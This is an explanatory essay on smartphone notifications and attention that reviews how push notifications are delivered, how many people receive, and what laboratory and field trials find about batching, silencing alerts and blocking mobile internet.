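# Smartphone notifications, attention and AI assistants

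## What are notifications, and in what sense could they harm attention?

A notification is a message that an app or a phone's operating system shows without the user asking for it, with or without a sound or vibration. Messaging apps use notifications to announce new messages, banks to flag payments, and games to bring back players who have stopped playing. Desktop computers showed alerts long before smartphones existed, but a phone is within reach for most of the day. Its apps can therefore prompt its owner at almost any minute, as Stach, Mulansky and colleagues point out in *Call to Action* (2024).

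Many phone owners and researchers suspect that notifications harm attention. This suspicion combines several claims, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. AI assistants also complicate the question, because they can sort and answer messages for a user but can also send messages of their own.

### From the sender's server to the lock screen

Most notifications start on a remote computer. Apple's *Setting up a remote notification server*, a guide for developers, describes how they reach an iPhone. The app first obtains a device token, which identifies that app on that phone, and passes it to the app maker's server. To send a notification, the server sends a request containing the token and the notification's content to the Apple Push Notification service (APNs). APNs keeps an encrypted connection open to the phone and forwards the notification over it. If the phone is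 offline, APNs can store the notification until the phone reconnects. Once the notification arrives, the operating system displays it, even if the app isn't running.

Google's counterpart is Firebase Cloud Messaging (FCM), and Firebase's *FCM Architectural Overview* describes much the same steps. The app registers and receives a token. The company's server then sends a request to Google's servers, which add a message ID and pass the message to a transport layer that delivers it to the phone. FCM can also send one message to everyone subscribed to a topic, so reaching a million phones takes the sender hardly more work than reaching one. For an iPhone, FCM passes the message to APNs, which delivers it. Some notifications need no remote server. A calendar app, for example, can schedule a reminder on the phone itself, which Stach and colleagues call a local push notification.

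Responsibility for an interruption is therefore split. The app's maker decides what the notification says and when to send it, while Apple or Google uses the operating system to control how it appears. The phone's owner can at least partly override both in the settings.

Android ranks notifications by importance, according to Android Developers, Google's documentation for app developers. The top level makes a sound and shows a pop-up over whatever app is open (Google calls this a heads-up notification; on iPhones it is a banner). The next level only makes a sound. Medium is silent, and low is silent and also puts no icon in the strip at the top of the screen. At every level, the notification stays in a drawer that the owner opens by swiping down, and a coloured dot (a badge) marks the app's icon. Notifications can also appear on the lock screen and on a paired watch. Do Not Disturb mode cuts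 sound and vibration but leaves the visual signs in place unless the owner chooses otherwise.

### How many arrive in a day

People are bad at reporting their own phone use. In *Why Are Smartphones Disruptive?*, Heitmayer asked 37 young adults to wear a tiny camera and then watch the footage, and they were often surprised by how much they used their phones. One said, "I don't even remember picking it up." Counts from phone records are more reliable than people's estimates, but the available counts come from small or unusual groups.

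A figure still cited for adults is 63.5 notifications a day. It comes from *An in situ study of mobile phone notifications* (2014), which logged the notifications of 15 people for a week. *PersoNo* (2025), a paper on notifications in mixed-reality headsets, repeats it as the average for mobile users in general, though a 2014 study of 15 people is weak evidence for that. *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) describes a newer experiment by the psychologist Hippolyte Fournier and colleagues with 180 university students, whose average age was about 21. The researchers collected three weeks of usage data from the students' phones, and Fournier puts the average at more than 100 notifications a day. The average for all adults is probably lower, since Stach and colleagues found that people under 30 receive more messaging and social media notifications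 than older people do.

Teenagers' counts vary even more. In Common Sense Media's *Teens Are Bombarded with Hundreds of Notifications a Day on Their Smartphones* (2023), an analysis of data from young people's phones, over half of the participants received 237 or more a day. *Within-Person Fluctuations in Objective Smartphone Use and Emotional Processes During Adolescence* (Rodman, Burns and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 112, less than half that number. Its participants were teenagers aged 12 to 17 from the Boston area. Between March 2021 and May 2022, those with iPhones sent in monthly screenshots of their Screen Time reports, and the researchers copied out the numbers by hand. Only 20 participants had iPhones, and their daily notifications from communication apps alone ranged from about 6 to 525. In a group this small, a few busy group chats can change the average considerably.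 Together, the two studies support only a rough estimate of one hundred to a few hundred notifications a day.

Part of the disagreement may also be about what counts as a notification. Stach and colleagues analysed 9.9 million notifications from 922 Android users, logged between 2018 and 2020. Their logging app made a new entry every time a notification changed, so they removed duplicates before counting. More than half of the remaining notifications came from messaging and email apps, with WhatsApp alone accounting for 35%. Nearly a quarter came from the phone's own system software, including Android's download manager, and few people have these in mind when they complain about notifications.

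These figures also don't measure interruptions. An interruption draws a person's attention away from what they were doing, whether or not they pick up the phone. A silent notification in the drawer may not interrupt anyone until the evening, and some notifications arrive while the owner is already looking at the screen.

### What notifications are worth, and what they cost

Most notifications are messages, and messages are also the best argument for notifications. A notification gets an urgent message to someone who might otherwise see it hours later. It can also save people from checking their phones. A parent waiting for word from a school can put the phone away, because it will sound if a message comes. Notifications also keep people in touch. *PersoNo* summarises earlier research in which users felt more connected when message alerts kept them up to date, and switching alerts off left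 people anxious and isolated. *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016), a study of 24 hours without push notifications, reports the mixed effects listed in its title.

Americans see similar benefits in the phone as a whole. *About half of Americans say they spend too much time* (Bishop, Sidoti and Anderson, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 9,750 US adults in May and June 2026. In the survey, 73% said their smartphone helps them stay informed, and 51% said it helps them feel connected to others.

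The standard account of how notifications could harm attention goes back to Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist. He argued in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Sending one more notification costs an app's maker almost nothing. The recipient bears the interruption cost, meaning the time, errors, effort or stress that the interruption causes. That cost doesn't appear in the maker's accounts, and the maker may well gain from the notification. Stach and colleagues cite a health service whose users supplied data five times as often once it began to send notifications. That is welcome in a health service, but a shopping app can use notifications in the same way.

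### Alerts from outside, checks from within

Alerts are not the only thing that can draw someone to a phone. In *Emotion-related impulsivity moderates the cognitive interference effect of smartphone availability*, Canale, Vieno and colleagues (2019) use an earlier review's distinction between exogenous and endogenous interruptions. Exogenous interruptions start with an outside cue, such as a ping or the sight of somebody else texting, while endogenous ones start within the person, as when a bored student feels an urge to do something more rewarding. If that urge leads the person to look at their phone without being prompted by an alert, this is a self-initiated check.

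People seem to check their phones unprompted far more often than in response to notifications. Heitmayer's cameras captured 1,130 phone interactions in over 200 hours of film, and users started 89% of them without a notification. Heitmayer concludes that the disruption comes from learned behaviour and not from the device.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. All 37 participants were between 21 and 29, most lived in or around London, and they chose when to wear the camera. More importantly, the 89% is a share of the occasions on which somebody used the phone, so it leaves out notifications that interrupted people's thinking but got no response. People may also have learned to check their phones from years of finding new messages there. In *An in situ study of mobile phone notifications*, participants typically saw new notifications within minutes even with the phone in silent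 mode, and they gave social pressure as one of the main reasons. Somebody who keeps glancing at a silent phone because a friend expects a quick answer is technically checking unprompted, but is still doing so because of messages.

Receiving notifications and checking a phone are at least partly separate. In a study by Rodman and colleagues, teenagers picked up their phones to open an app about 85 times a day, and the number of notifications accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in pickups. People could therefore still check their phones often with every alert turned off.

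### Four kinds of harm

The smallest of the possible harms is a momentary loss of concentration. To test for it, researchers give people a demanding task, send alerts at chosen moments, and compare their speed and errors with and without the alerts. In Fournier's laboratory experiment, each notification slowed people by about seven seconds. On its own, this delay is small, since a hundred of them add up to less than twelve minutes a day.

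More seriously, interruptions may break the day into pieces too short for anything difficult. *From Screen Time to Daily Rhythms* (Toth, Parry and Emmer, 2025) studied 1,797 German adults using phone records and short questionnaires during the day. Most sessions lasted under seven minutes, and younger people's use was more fragmented than older people's. But a short session can be harmless, as when someone checks a bus timetable. To show harm, researchers would need to know what people were doing when they broke off, how long they took to get back to it, and whether this improves when fewer alerts arrive. Phone logs don't record what people were doing beforehand, so Heitmayer used cameras. Aalto University's *Fragmented phone use, not total screen time, is the main driver* describes research linking information overload to frequent short checks, though feeling overloaded may also lead people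 to check more.

Phone use may also affect wellbeing, including sleep. In the Pew survey, 41% of adults said that using their phone hurts how much they sleep, while 5% said it helps. Among adults under 30, 62% reported harm. Adults were evenly divided on mood, with about half seeing no effect. Studies that measure phone use directly find weaker links than the public debate might suggest. University of Oregon's *Study finds minimal link between smartphone use and adult well-being* describes the largest, which covered more than 250,000 days of use by over 10,000 US adults and found little evidence of a link with mental wellbeing. Google Research collaborated on it, and Google has an obvious interest in the result, but the size of the dataset and the use of logs instead of self-reports make the finding more credible. For adolescents, *Digital distraction and adolescent development* (Colakoglu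 and van Golen, 2026) reviews the literature and finds modest but consistent associations between excessive use and disturbed sleep, reduced attention, and symptoms such as anxiety in some teenagers. These findings all concern phone use in general. Showing that notifications in particular cause harm would require measuring sleep and mood over weeks in people whose phones differ only in the alerts they deliver.

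The last harm is loss of control over one's own time, which can occur even when mood and concentration don't suffer. Critics say the usual cause is attention capture, meaning design that draws or holds a person's attention for the designer's benefit, beyond what the person would choose on reflection. Pew found that 53% of US adults say they spend too much time on their smartphone and 45% tried to cut back in the past year, but only a quarter of those who tried say they were very or extremely successful. These figures are consistent with attention capture but don't prove it, and regret about an evening of scrolling may have nothing to do with notifications. A proper test would be to ask people in advance how they want to spend their time, log what they do, and check whether changing their alerts narrows the gap between the two.

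Most of the findings on daily life are correlations, which don't show what caused what. People who receive many notifications may have more friends, more demanding jobs, or less patience with boredom than people who receive few, and any of these could affect how they sleep or concentrate. A correlation also doesn't show which change came first. In Rodman and colleagues' study, when teenagers were in a better mood than usual, they received fewer notifications overall the following month. The mood came first here, but someone who saw only the correlation might have concluded that notifications were lowering the teenagers' mood.

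A randomised trial deals with this by assigning treatments by chance. If a coin toss determines whose notifications go off, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure, so a later difference too large for luck must come from the notifications. Fournier's study contains both randomised and observational evidence. The researchers randomly assigned students to see what they believed were their own notifications, somebody else's, or a blurred pop-up, so differences between those groups can be interpreted causally. *Attention hijacked*, the resulting paper, also reports larger disruptions among students who received more notifications and checked more often in daily life. The researchers didn't assign those habits, and easily distracted people may leave more alerts switched on.

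Trials also have weaknesses. Participants know whether their phone has been silenced, and those who expect to feel calmer may report feeling calmer. A trial of a week or two cannot show how ten years of alerts affect a person's mental habits. It also tests the effect of silencing one person's phone while friends and colleagues still expect fast replies, which could be quite different from the effect of silencing everyone's.

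## What happens to concentration when a phone alerts?

An alert can disturb people's concentration even if they never touch the phone. In Fournier's experiment, the most detailed on this question, the disturbance lasted about seven seconds. This figure measures something different from the 23 minutes that many productivity articles say people need to recover from an interruption.

### Seven seconds of slower answers

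The 180 students in Fournier's study did a Stroop task, a standard test of focused attention. The name of a colour appears on a screen in a different colour, such as the word "blue" in red letters, and the participant has to name the colour of the letters. People read automatically, so they have to suppress the word to answer correctly, which takes effort and slows them down. While the students worked, phone-style notifications popped up on the same screen.

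A notification might distract people because it appears suddenly, because they have learned to associate it with messages, or because it may matter to them personally. To separate these causes, the researchers used three kinds of notification and showed each to a group of 60 students. One group saw blurred pop-ups that moved like notifications but were unreadable, so only the sudden movement could distract them. Another saw somebody else's notifications, which looked like real social media alerts but had no personal meaning. The researchers told the last group that their phones were synced to the computer, so that they would believe the messages were their own.

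Dolan reports that all three groups slowed down after a notification, and that the students who believed the messages were their own slowed down most. Hendrick writes in *How Much Cognitive Damage Does A Phone Notification Actually Do?* that the effect of the blurred pop-ups was barely statistically significant, other people's notifications had a moderate effect, and the supposedly personal ones had an effect size of d = 0.62. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. These differences are good evidence that an alert's meaning distracts people more than its sudden appearance does.

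Relevance also mattered among students who believed the messages were real. Notifications that stirred a strong emotion or a strong wish to look slowed them for longer. An eye tracker recorded their pupils, which widen when people are aroused or thinking hard, and the changes in pupil size matched the delays. That supports the main result, although pupils also react to movement and screen brightness. Anxiety was not clearly linked to how much notifications disrupted this group. But these students mostly found the notifications pleasant, so this may not hold for messages that people dread.

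The students' daily notifications and phone checks predicted disruption much better than their total screen time did. Hendrick reports that when the researchers combined the two counts into one score, the students with the highest scores were disrupted more than three times as much as those with the lowest. One possible reason is that each rewarding message makes the next alert harder to ignore. The result counts against the idea that people get used to notifications, because in that case the students who received the most should have reacted the least.

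### Missed calls and phantom buzzes

Fournier's notifications were hard to miss because they appeared on the screen the students were already looking at. In 2015, Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert found that phone alerts disrupted people even when they left their phones alone. They gave students the Sustained Attention to Response Task. In the usual version, digits appear one after another and the participant presses a key for every digit except one. The task is deliberately dull, and people whose thoughts drift tend to press the key when they shouldn't.

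Colby College's *A Tip on How to Improve Your Focus* describes an experiment in which students did the first half of a test undisturbed. During the second half, one group received four calls on their own phones, another received four texts, and a control group received nothing. Nobody answered or looked, but both groups with alerts made more mistakes than the control group. Benton Institute's *Push Notifications Are as Distracting as Phone Calls* puts the number of students at more than 150.

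The researchers' explanation was mind wandering. A ring lasts seconds, but someone may keep wondering who called. If that is right, an alert can damage sustained attention (the ability to keep concentrating on one task) for longer than it slows a person's answers.

Reports of this study often describe an unanswered alert as just as distracting as using the phone. That claim compares the students' errors with results from other experiments, including some on distracted driving. Colby College notes that researchers would have to test both in one study to be sure. Benton Institute's report treats calls and texts as equally harmful, while Colby College's mentions some evidence that calls were worse.

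In *Cell Phone Notifications Harm Attention*, Kaminske, Brown and colleagues (2022) also found that notifications slowed people down, in a test of 105 participants who completed five versions of a Stroop task. It made no difference whether the phone was the participant's own, whereas Fournier's students reacted most to messages they thought were theirs.

*The hidden cost of a smartphone* (Upshaw, Stevens and colleagues, 2022), a study with brain recordings, found a far smaller effect. Students looked for a target letter in figures made up of smaller letters. Before each figure, they heard either a vibrating phone or an artificial tone of similar length and volume through earphones. The 69 students in the main analysis took an average of 433 milliseconds to respond after the phone sound and 430 after the tone, an effect size of 0.04. They made no more errors after the phone sound than after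 the tone.

This result contradicts Fournier's less than it seems to. Upshaw and colleagues compared a phone with another noise, so they measured only the extra distraction that comes from sounding like a phone. Each student also heard the vibration 320 times in about 75 minutes, and it never meant that a message had arrived. If alerts distract people mainly because they might mean something, a meaningless buzz repeated hundreds of times should have very little effect.

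The brain recordings are difficult to interpret, so speed and errors are better evidence for now. Electrodes on the scalps of 54 students picked up the N2, a dip in voltage roughly 200 to 350 milliseconds after something appears. Researchers associate it with cognitive control, which includes the ability to hold back a wrong response. The N2 was slightly larger after phone sounds (d = 0.13). Upshaw and colleagues mostly interpret this as more control, but at one point they describe it as less. Kim, Kim and Kang (2016), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Smartphone Push Notifications on Task Performance*, found a smaller N2 when a phone vibrated during the task, though they tested only 14 people.

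### Twelve minutes a day?

Fournier accepts that each delay is small but argues that the delays matter because notifications are so frequent. A hundred alerts a day, each followed by a seven-second slowdown, add up to just under 12 minutes of slower work. The time lost is less than that because people kept working during the slowdown, and it depends on how much slower they were. If an alert made someone work 10% more slowly for seven seconds, to take an illustrative figure, they would lose 0.7 seconds, or 70 seconds over a hundred alerts. They would lose the full 12 minutes only if every alert stopped their work completely for seven seconds.

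The sum also counts the many alerts that arrive when people aren't concentrating on anything, such as on the bus or during meals. Alerts also come in bursts, so their seven-second periods can overlap, as when a group chat produces five messages in ten seconds. Some alerts, such as a notice that a download has finished, are too dull to distract anyone for long. People may also get used to alerts over the course of a day, though Fournier's results give little sign that heavy users have done so over the years.

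On the other hand, the sum covers only alerts that people ignore, which leaves out most of what people complain about. Somebody who picks up the phone to answer a message spends time on the answer, and perhaps on other things on the phone, and then has to work out where they were. Even very short breaks can cause mistakes at this point. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* (Christodoulou and Roussos, 2025) cites an experiment in which interruptions of 2.8 seconds led to more errors in a task with a fixed sequence of steps. The sum also leaves out stress. The laboratory figure is therefore a poor guide to the total harm, which could be higher or lower, and trials that change people's alerts in daily life are a better one.

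### Where the 23 minutes come from

The best-known estimate of how long people take to recover from an interruption comes from Gloria Mark, who studies digital distraction at the University of California, Irvine. In the popular version, quoted here from UC Irvine's notice of a *Forbes* article, people need over 23 minutes to "fully regain focus" on a task. If that were true of every phone notification, someone who received a hundred a day would need more than 38 hours to recover from them.

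For *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), researchers followed 24 managers, analysts and software developers at a company that provided technology and accounting services to bond managers. They sat near each person for about three days and timed each activity to the second. They grouped these activities into "working spheres", meaning projects or tasks with a common purpose, such as fixing a client's software. On average, people spent 11 minutes in a working sphere before they switched or something interrupted them.

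When people broke off a piece of work and returned to it the same day, the average gap was 25 minutes and 26 seconds. The more famous figure, 23 minutes and 15 seconds, comes from a larger group of 36 people, who resumed about 82% of their interrupted work the same day. Mark gave the 23-minute figure in an interview with Gallup and in the slides *The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008).

These studies measured the time between a person leaving a task and returning to it. They didn't measure how well the person concentrated afterwards. People spent most of that time dealing with the interruption and then working on about two other things, rather than recovering their concentration. Somebody who stopped writing a report to help a colleague, answered some emails and then went back to the report might have concentrated well throughout. Personal breaks, including lunch, could also count as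 interruptions.

The average also doesn't describe the typical case well. In the 2005 study, the standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the average. Since a gap can't be shorter than zero, a spread that wide suggests that a few very long gaps pulled the average up and that people usually came back sooner than the average.

Phone notifications played almost no part in these studies, the first of which appeared two years before the first iPhone. In Mark's slides, the most common interruption is a person walking into the worker's cubicle, at 26% of the total. Email notifications account for 14.5% and ringing phones for 10%. People interrupted themselves in 44% of cases, for example by leaving their desks or checking something on the computer.

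Still, the workers described having trouble getting back into a task. One sometimes forgot what he had been testing and tested it again. They found interruptions about a different project particularly disruptive, while questions about their current work could be useful. But these accounts came from interviews, and the researchers did not time how long people took to resume their work.

The News & Advance reports that people in Mark's research spent an average of two and a half minutes on one screen before switching in 2004, 75 seconds in 2012 and 47 seconds in a 2016 study. Observers with stopwatches made the first measurement, but software made the later ones and may well have caught quick switches that an observer would miss. People can also switch screens often because their work requires it, so the figures don't measure how long they were able to concentrate.

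### Faster work, more stress

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment designed to measure the burden of getting back to work after an interruption. Forty-eight people, most of them German university students, played a human resources manager with an inbox full of email. They had to answer 12 emails quickly, correctly and politely in each of three conditions. In one, they worked without interruption. In the other two, a "supervisor" contacted them about every two minutes, by phone or instant message, with questions they had to answer at once. Some questions concerned human resources, and others concerned unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for a company party.

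The researchers subtracted the time spent on the supervisor's questions. If people needed extra time to find their place again, they should therefore have taken longer over the emails when interrupted. In fact they were faster:

| Average result | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
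| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (scale of 1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

When interrupted, people spent about 10% less time on their emails, partly because they wrote emails that were 4% to 7% shorter. Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions also work faster to make up for the time they will lose. The number of errors barely changed and the emails were just as polite, but people reported clearly more stress, frustration and effort. Interrupting questions that were related to the task did not affect speed significantly differently from unrelated ones, although the office workers had said that related interruptions were helpful.

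The researchers point out that people may have been slow just after each question and then worked fast enough to make up for it, so the experiment doesn't prove that getting back to a task takes no time. It does show that studies measuring only speed and errors could miss harm to people who are working harder to keep up. The interrupted sessions also lasted only about 20 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could keep up that pace all day.

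A supervisor who wants an immediate answer is also very different from a notification that can wait, so the results probably apply best to work chats and messages from a boss, and less well to offers from a shopping app.

### Does a silent phone distract people?

A stronger claim is that a phone harms concentration even without making a sound. In the best-known study, published by Ward and colleagues in 2017, people left their phones on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room while they took tests. The tests measured working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People did worse when the phone was close by, even if they weren't looking at it. Whether it was switched on made no difference.

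According to this explanation, which became known as "brain drain", people have a limited capacity for controlling their attention, and if they use some of it to keep their minds off the phone, less remains for the test. The idea is plausible, but later experiments have given conflicting results. *The mere presence of a smartphone reduces basal attentional performance* (Skowronek, Seifert and Lindberg, 2023) reviews several of them. Ruiz Pardo and Minda repeated one of Ward's experiments with the same tasks and the same three phone locations, and found that location made no difference. Canale and colleagues found an effect only when the phone was switched on, though muted, and suggested that the possibility of a message distracted people. But in Ward's experiments a switched-off phone impaired performance just as much, which doesn't fit that explanation.

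Several researchers have suggested that a nearby phone only interferes with difficult tasks. Skowronek and colleagues' experiment is evidence against this. Their participants had a simple job, crossing out every d that had two marks in rows of similar characters, and those with a switched-off phone face down on the desk did worse than those whose phone was outside the room. But each group had only 21 people, and groups that small can easily differ by chance. The participants also took the test at home over a video call and were told where to put their phones, so they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

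Christodoulou and Roussos tested 144 people aged 18 to 25 and found that having a phone present had no significant effect on attention. They chose a sample size that would give them an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect (d = 0.5), so their result makes a medium or large effect less likely, but they could easily have missed a small one. Participants' reports of how much their phones distract them didn't match their test performance.

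The mixed results on silent phones could reflect a small effect in some people or tasks, or no effect at all if the positive findings came from chance or participants' expectations. Leaving a phone in another room during difficult work takes little effort and may help, if only because it makes checking the phone less convenient. But the evidence that alerts distract people is much stronger than the evidence that silent phones do. Kaminske and colleagues tested both in the same 105 people, and only the notifications slowed them down.

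## Do people do better with fewer notifications?

If every alert slows people down for about seven seconds, fewer alerts should help. But laboratory tests leave out much of daily life, including the worry about missing an important message. In field trials, researchers change the notifications on people's own phones for a week or more, ask how they feel, and sometimes log what they do. So far, the results favour delivering notifications a few times a day over switching them off altogether.

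### Three deliveries a day

Batching means holding notifications back and delivering them together at set times. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) tested it on 237 smartphone owners in India, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Their average age was 30, only 19% were women, and 42% worked in information technology.

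For the first week, everyone received notifications as usual and filled in a survey each evening. For the next two weeks, an Android app controlled the notifications. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive them as usual, every hour, three times a day (at 9am, 3pm and 9pm), or never. The app held back only the alerts, so people could still open apps such as WhatsApp and read new messages.

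| Average over two weeks | As usual | Every hour | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone unlocks | 57.3 | 50.0 | 37.2 | 46.0 |
| Inattention (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.52 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 2.59 |
| Stress (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| Good mood (1 to 7) | 5.42 | 5.58 | 5.83 | 5.35 |
| Felt productive (1 to 7) | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94 | 4.50 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17 |
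| Felt they were missing important notifications (1 to 7) | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |

People who received notifications three times a day reported less inattention (d = 0.65), less stress (d = 0.40) and a better mood (d = 0.49) than people who received them as usual. They also felt more productive and unlocked their phones about a third less often. Hourly delivery made almost no difference, except that people felt less interrupted. People who received no notifications also felt less interrupted, but they concentrated no better and were more anxious than those who received them as usual.

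Medium-sized effects are surprisingly large for such a small change, and they should be treated with caution. All the results except the unlocks are self-reported, and participants knew how their notifications had changed. Fitz and colleagues argue that expectations are unlikely to explain the results, because participants who looked back on the study several weeks later didn't report noticing the benefits. This is only weak evidence, since people can forget what they expected. The groups also gave similar answers when the survey asked directly whether they had felt distracted that day. The researchers suggest that people are now so used to distraction that they no longer notice it, but the effect on attention may also be less reliable than the inattention score suggests.

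The trial compared three groups with the usual arrangement on 28 outcome measures, making 84 comparisons. At the standard threshold, about four would be statistically significant by chance alone. Nineteen were, so the results are unlikely to be all due to chance, although many of the measures overlap. But each group had only about 60 people, and the researchers excluded another 108 who had answered too few surveys. Three of the six authors represented Synapse, the company that built the app, though the app was not on sale.

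The app also recorded how many notifications people received, which was far more than they thought. They wanted about half the number they thought they were getting.

### Why silence did worse than batching

Fitz and colleagues think that worry cancelled out the benefits of fewer interruptions. People who received no notifications were afraid of missing something, and this fear may have used up the attention they would otherwise have gained. Their higher scores for phone-related fear of missing out statistically accounted for their extra anxiety. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation within the trial and doesn't prove that the fear caused the anxiety.

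It also can't be the whole explanation. People who received notifications three times a day were just as likely to feel that they were missing important ones, yet they were not significantly more anxious than people with normal phones. The difference may be how long the uncertainty lasted. Someone whose notifications arrive at 3pm will find out then whether anyone has written, while someone who gets none has to keep opening apps to find out, or accept not knowing.

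Predictable timing could also help by making phone checking less habit-forming. Rewards at unpredictable times are especially good at making people and animals repeat a behaviour, which is one reason slot machines are hard to leave. Notifications normally arrive at unpredictable times, while batches arrive on a schedule. But hourly batches were as predictable as the three daily ones and did very little, so the number of deliveries probably matters too.

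The app may have made going without notifications harder than necessary, because participants couldn't change its settings. Someone expecting a call from a hospital, for example, couldn't turn alerts back on for the afternoon. Friends and colleagues presumably still expected quick replies, and that expectation made some of the 30 volunteers in *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* anxious during their 24 hours without notifications.

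Some people may feel less left out without notifications. *Fear of Missing Out, Mental Wellbeing, and Social Connectedness*, a trial of seven days without social media, quotes a participant who was thinking of turning notifications off because they "make me feel more like I'm missing out". An alert about what friends are doing could well have that effect, whereas getting no alerts leaves people wondering whether somebody needs them.

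### A week with alerts off

*Beyond the Buzz* (Dekker, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025) tested the common advice to turn notifications off. The researchers preregistered the trial, recording their plans in advance so that they couldn't later pick out whichever results looked best. The trial was randomised and had 205 participants, and the treatment was a week without notifications. The researchers logged phone use directly and asked participants about their experiences in a daily diary.

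Turning notifications off didn't change how often people checked their phones or how long they used them. People also reported no change in productivity, distraction, their sense of control, or how much the phone was on their minds. They felt that checking had become less of a habit and more of a choice, but they were more afraid of missing out. People who were generally prone to this fear didn't change their phone use any more or less than others.

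This is strong evidence that, at least over a week, alerts are not the main reason people spend so long on their phones. It also fits the results for the people in India who received no notifications. They too gained little in attention, worried more about missing things, and said they more often had a specific reason for checking their phones. The two trials used different methods in different countries, which makes their agreement somewhat more convincing.

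An earlier trial was more encouraging. Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2016), in *Silence Your Phones*, asked 221 students at the University of British Columbia to spend one week with alerts on and their phones within reach or sight, and another with alerts off and their phones out of sight. Half began with the quiet week. After each week, the students rated how often they had experienced 18 symptoms of inattention and hyperactivity, based on the diagnostic criteria for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

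On a scale of 1 to 4, students' inattention averaged 2.38 with alerts on and 2.27 with alerts off, and their hyperactivity averaged 2.11 and 2.01. Kushlev and colleagues call these effects medium-sized (d = 0.44 and 0.45), but the differences are only about a fifth of the standard deviation of the students' scores, which would make them small by the usual convention. On a scale of 0 to 6, students' ratings of how interrupted they felt fell from 2.64 with alerts on to 2.03 with alerts off, so they still felt some interruption during the week without alerts. They felt no more interrupted during the week with alerts on than in their normal lives, so the trial in effect compared an ordinary phone with a quieter one.

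The quiet week had no direct effect on productivity or wellbeing. Students whose attention improved more tended to feel more productive and more connected to other people, but a good week could easily have improved all three. The researchers don't think notifications cause ADHD or that silencing them treats it.

The students probably got a better result partly because they also put their phones away, which made self-initiated checks less convenient and may have reduced them. They could also override the instructions when they needed to, unlike the people whose notifications Fitz's app controlled. Since every student experienced both conditions, they could easily guess which week was supposed to feel better. *Beyond the Buzz* cites a later trial by Wasmuth and colleagues (2022), in which limiting phone distractions reduced symptoms of hyperactivity but not of inattention. The effect on inattention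 is therefore not well established.

Averages may also hide opposite reactions. Kushlev and colleagues mention a study of office workers who disabled email notifications for a week. Some checked their email less than before, while others checked it more to avoid missing anything. Fike (2026), in *The Simple Phone Habit That Can Quietly Make You More Anxious*, reports similar research on muted phones. With such opposite reactions, the average in a trial like Dekker's could stay the same even if silence affected many participants.

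### Two weeks without mobile internet

The largest changes in phone use come from a trial that blocked much more than notifications. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 iPhone owners in the United States and Canada, with an average age of 32, and asked them to install Freedom, an app that can block a phone's internet access, including over Wi-Fi. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. The researchers randomly assigned one group to block the internet on their phones for the first two weeks and the other for the next two, so the second group could serve as a comparison while it waited.

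Most people found this too hard. Of the 467 who agreed to it, 266 set up the blocker and 119 kept it active for at least 10 of the 14 days. The main analysis included everyone who completed all the surveys, whether or not they kept the internet blocked. If the researchers had counted only the 119, they would have been comparing unusually determined people with everybody else.

Average screen time in the first group fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, then rose to 265 after the two weeks ended. Wellbeing improved (dz = 0.46), as did mental health (dz = 0.57) and sustained attention (dz = 0.24). The waiting group didn't change on any of these measures until its own turn came, when it improved by similar amounts. Dz divides the average change by how much the change varies from person to person, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the d values in the notification trials.

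The attention result is especially useful because it doesn't depend on self-reports. In a five-minute test similar to the one in Stothart's experiment, participants had to press a key for every picture of a city but not for pictures of mountains, which made up 10% of the total. Practice can't explain the improvement, because the waiting group took the same test and didn't get better until it had blocked mobile internet. Castelo and colleagues compare the gain to being about ten years younger. But people who have just given up mobile internet for a study may try harder on such a test.

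The researchers' comparison with antidepressants is less informative. Symptoms of depression improved more than they do on average with antidepressants, but drug trials usually compare a medicine with a placebo that patients can't tell apart from it. These participants knew what they were giving up, and 83% of them were keen to use their phones less. The researchers also warn that the samples and treatments are very different.

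They also report that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes, but people's scores go up and down anyway. In the waiting group, 47% improved in wellbeing during the first two weeks, 52% in mental health and 46% in attention. If these changes were independent, about 86% of people would have improved on at least one measure without any treatment. The true figure is probably lower, because the changes are probably related, but the averages are still much better evidence than the 91%.

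The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from having fewer notifications. Blocking the internet stopped alerts from WhatsApp, Instagram and news apps, but also removed feeds, videos and games. Calls and text messages could still interrupt people. Participants spent more time exercising, outdoors and with other people, and slept slightly more (dz = 0.14). These changes statistically accounted for part of the gains in wellbeing and mental health, and they have more to do with free time than with alerts.

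None of the changes accounted for the gain in attention. Fewer alerts might have helped, but so might having less to look at during a dull moment. Researchers could separate these explanations by silencing alerts in one group while leaving its apps available, and blocking the apps in another group while still announcing new messages.

### Limits on phone use

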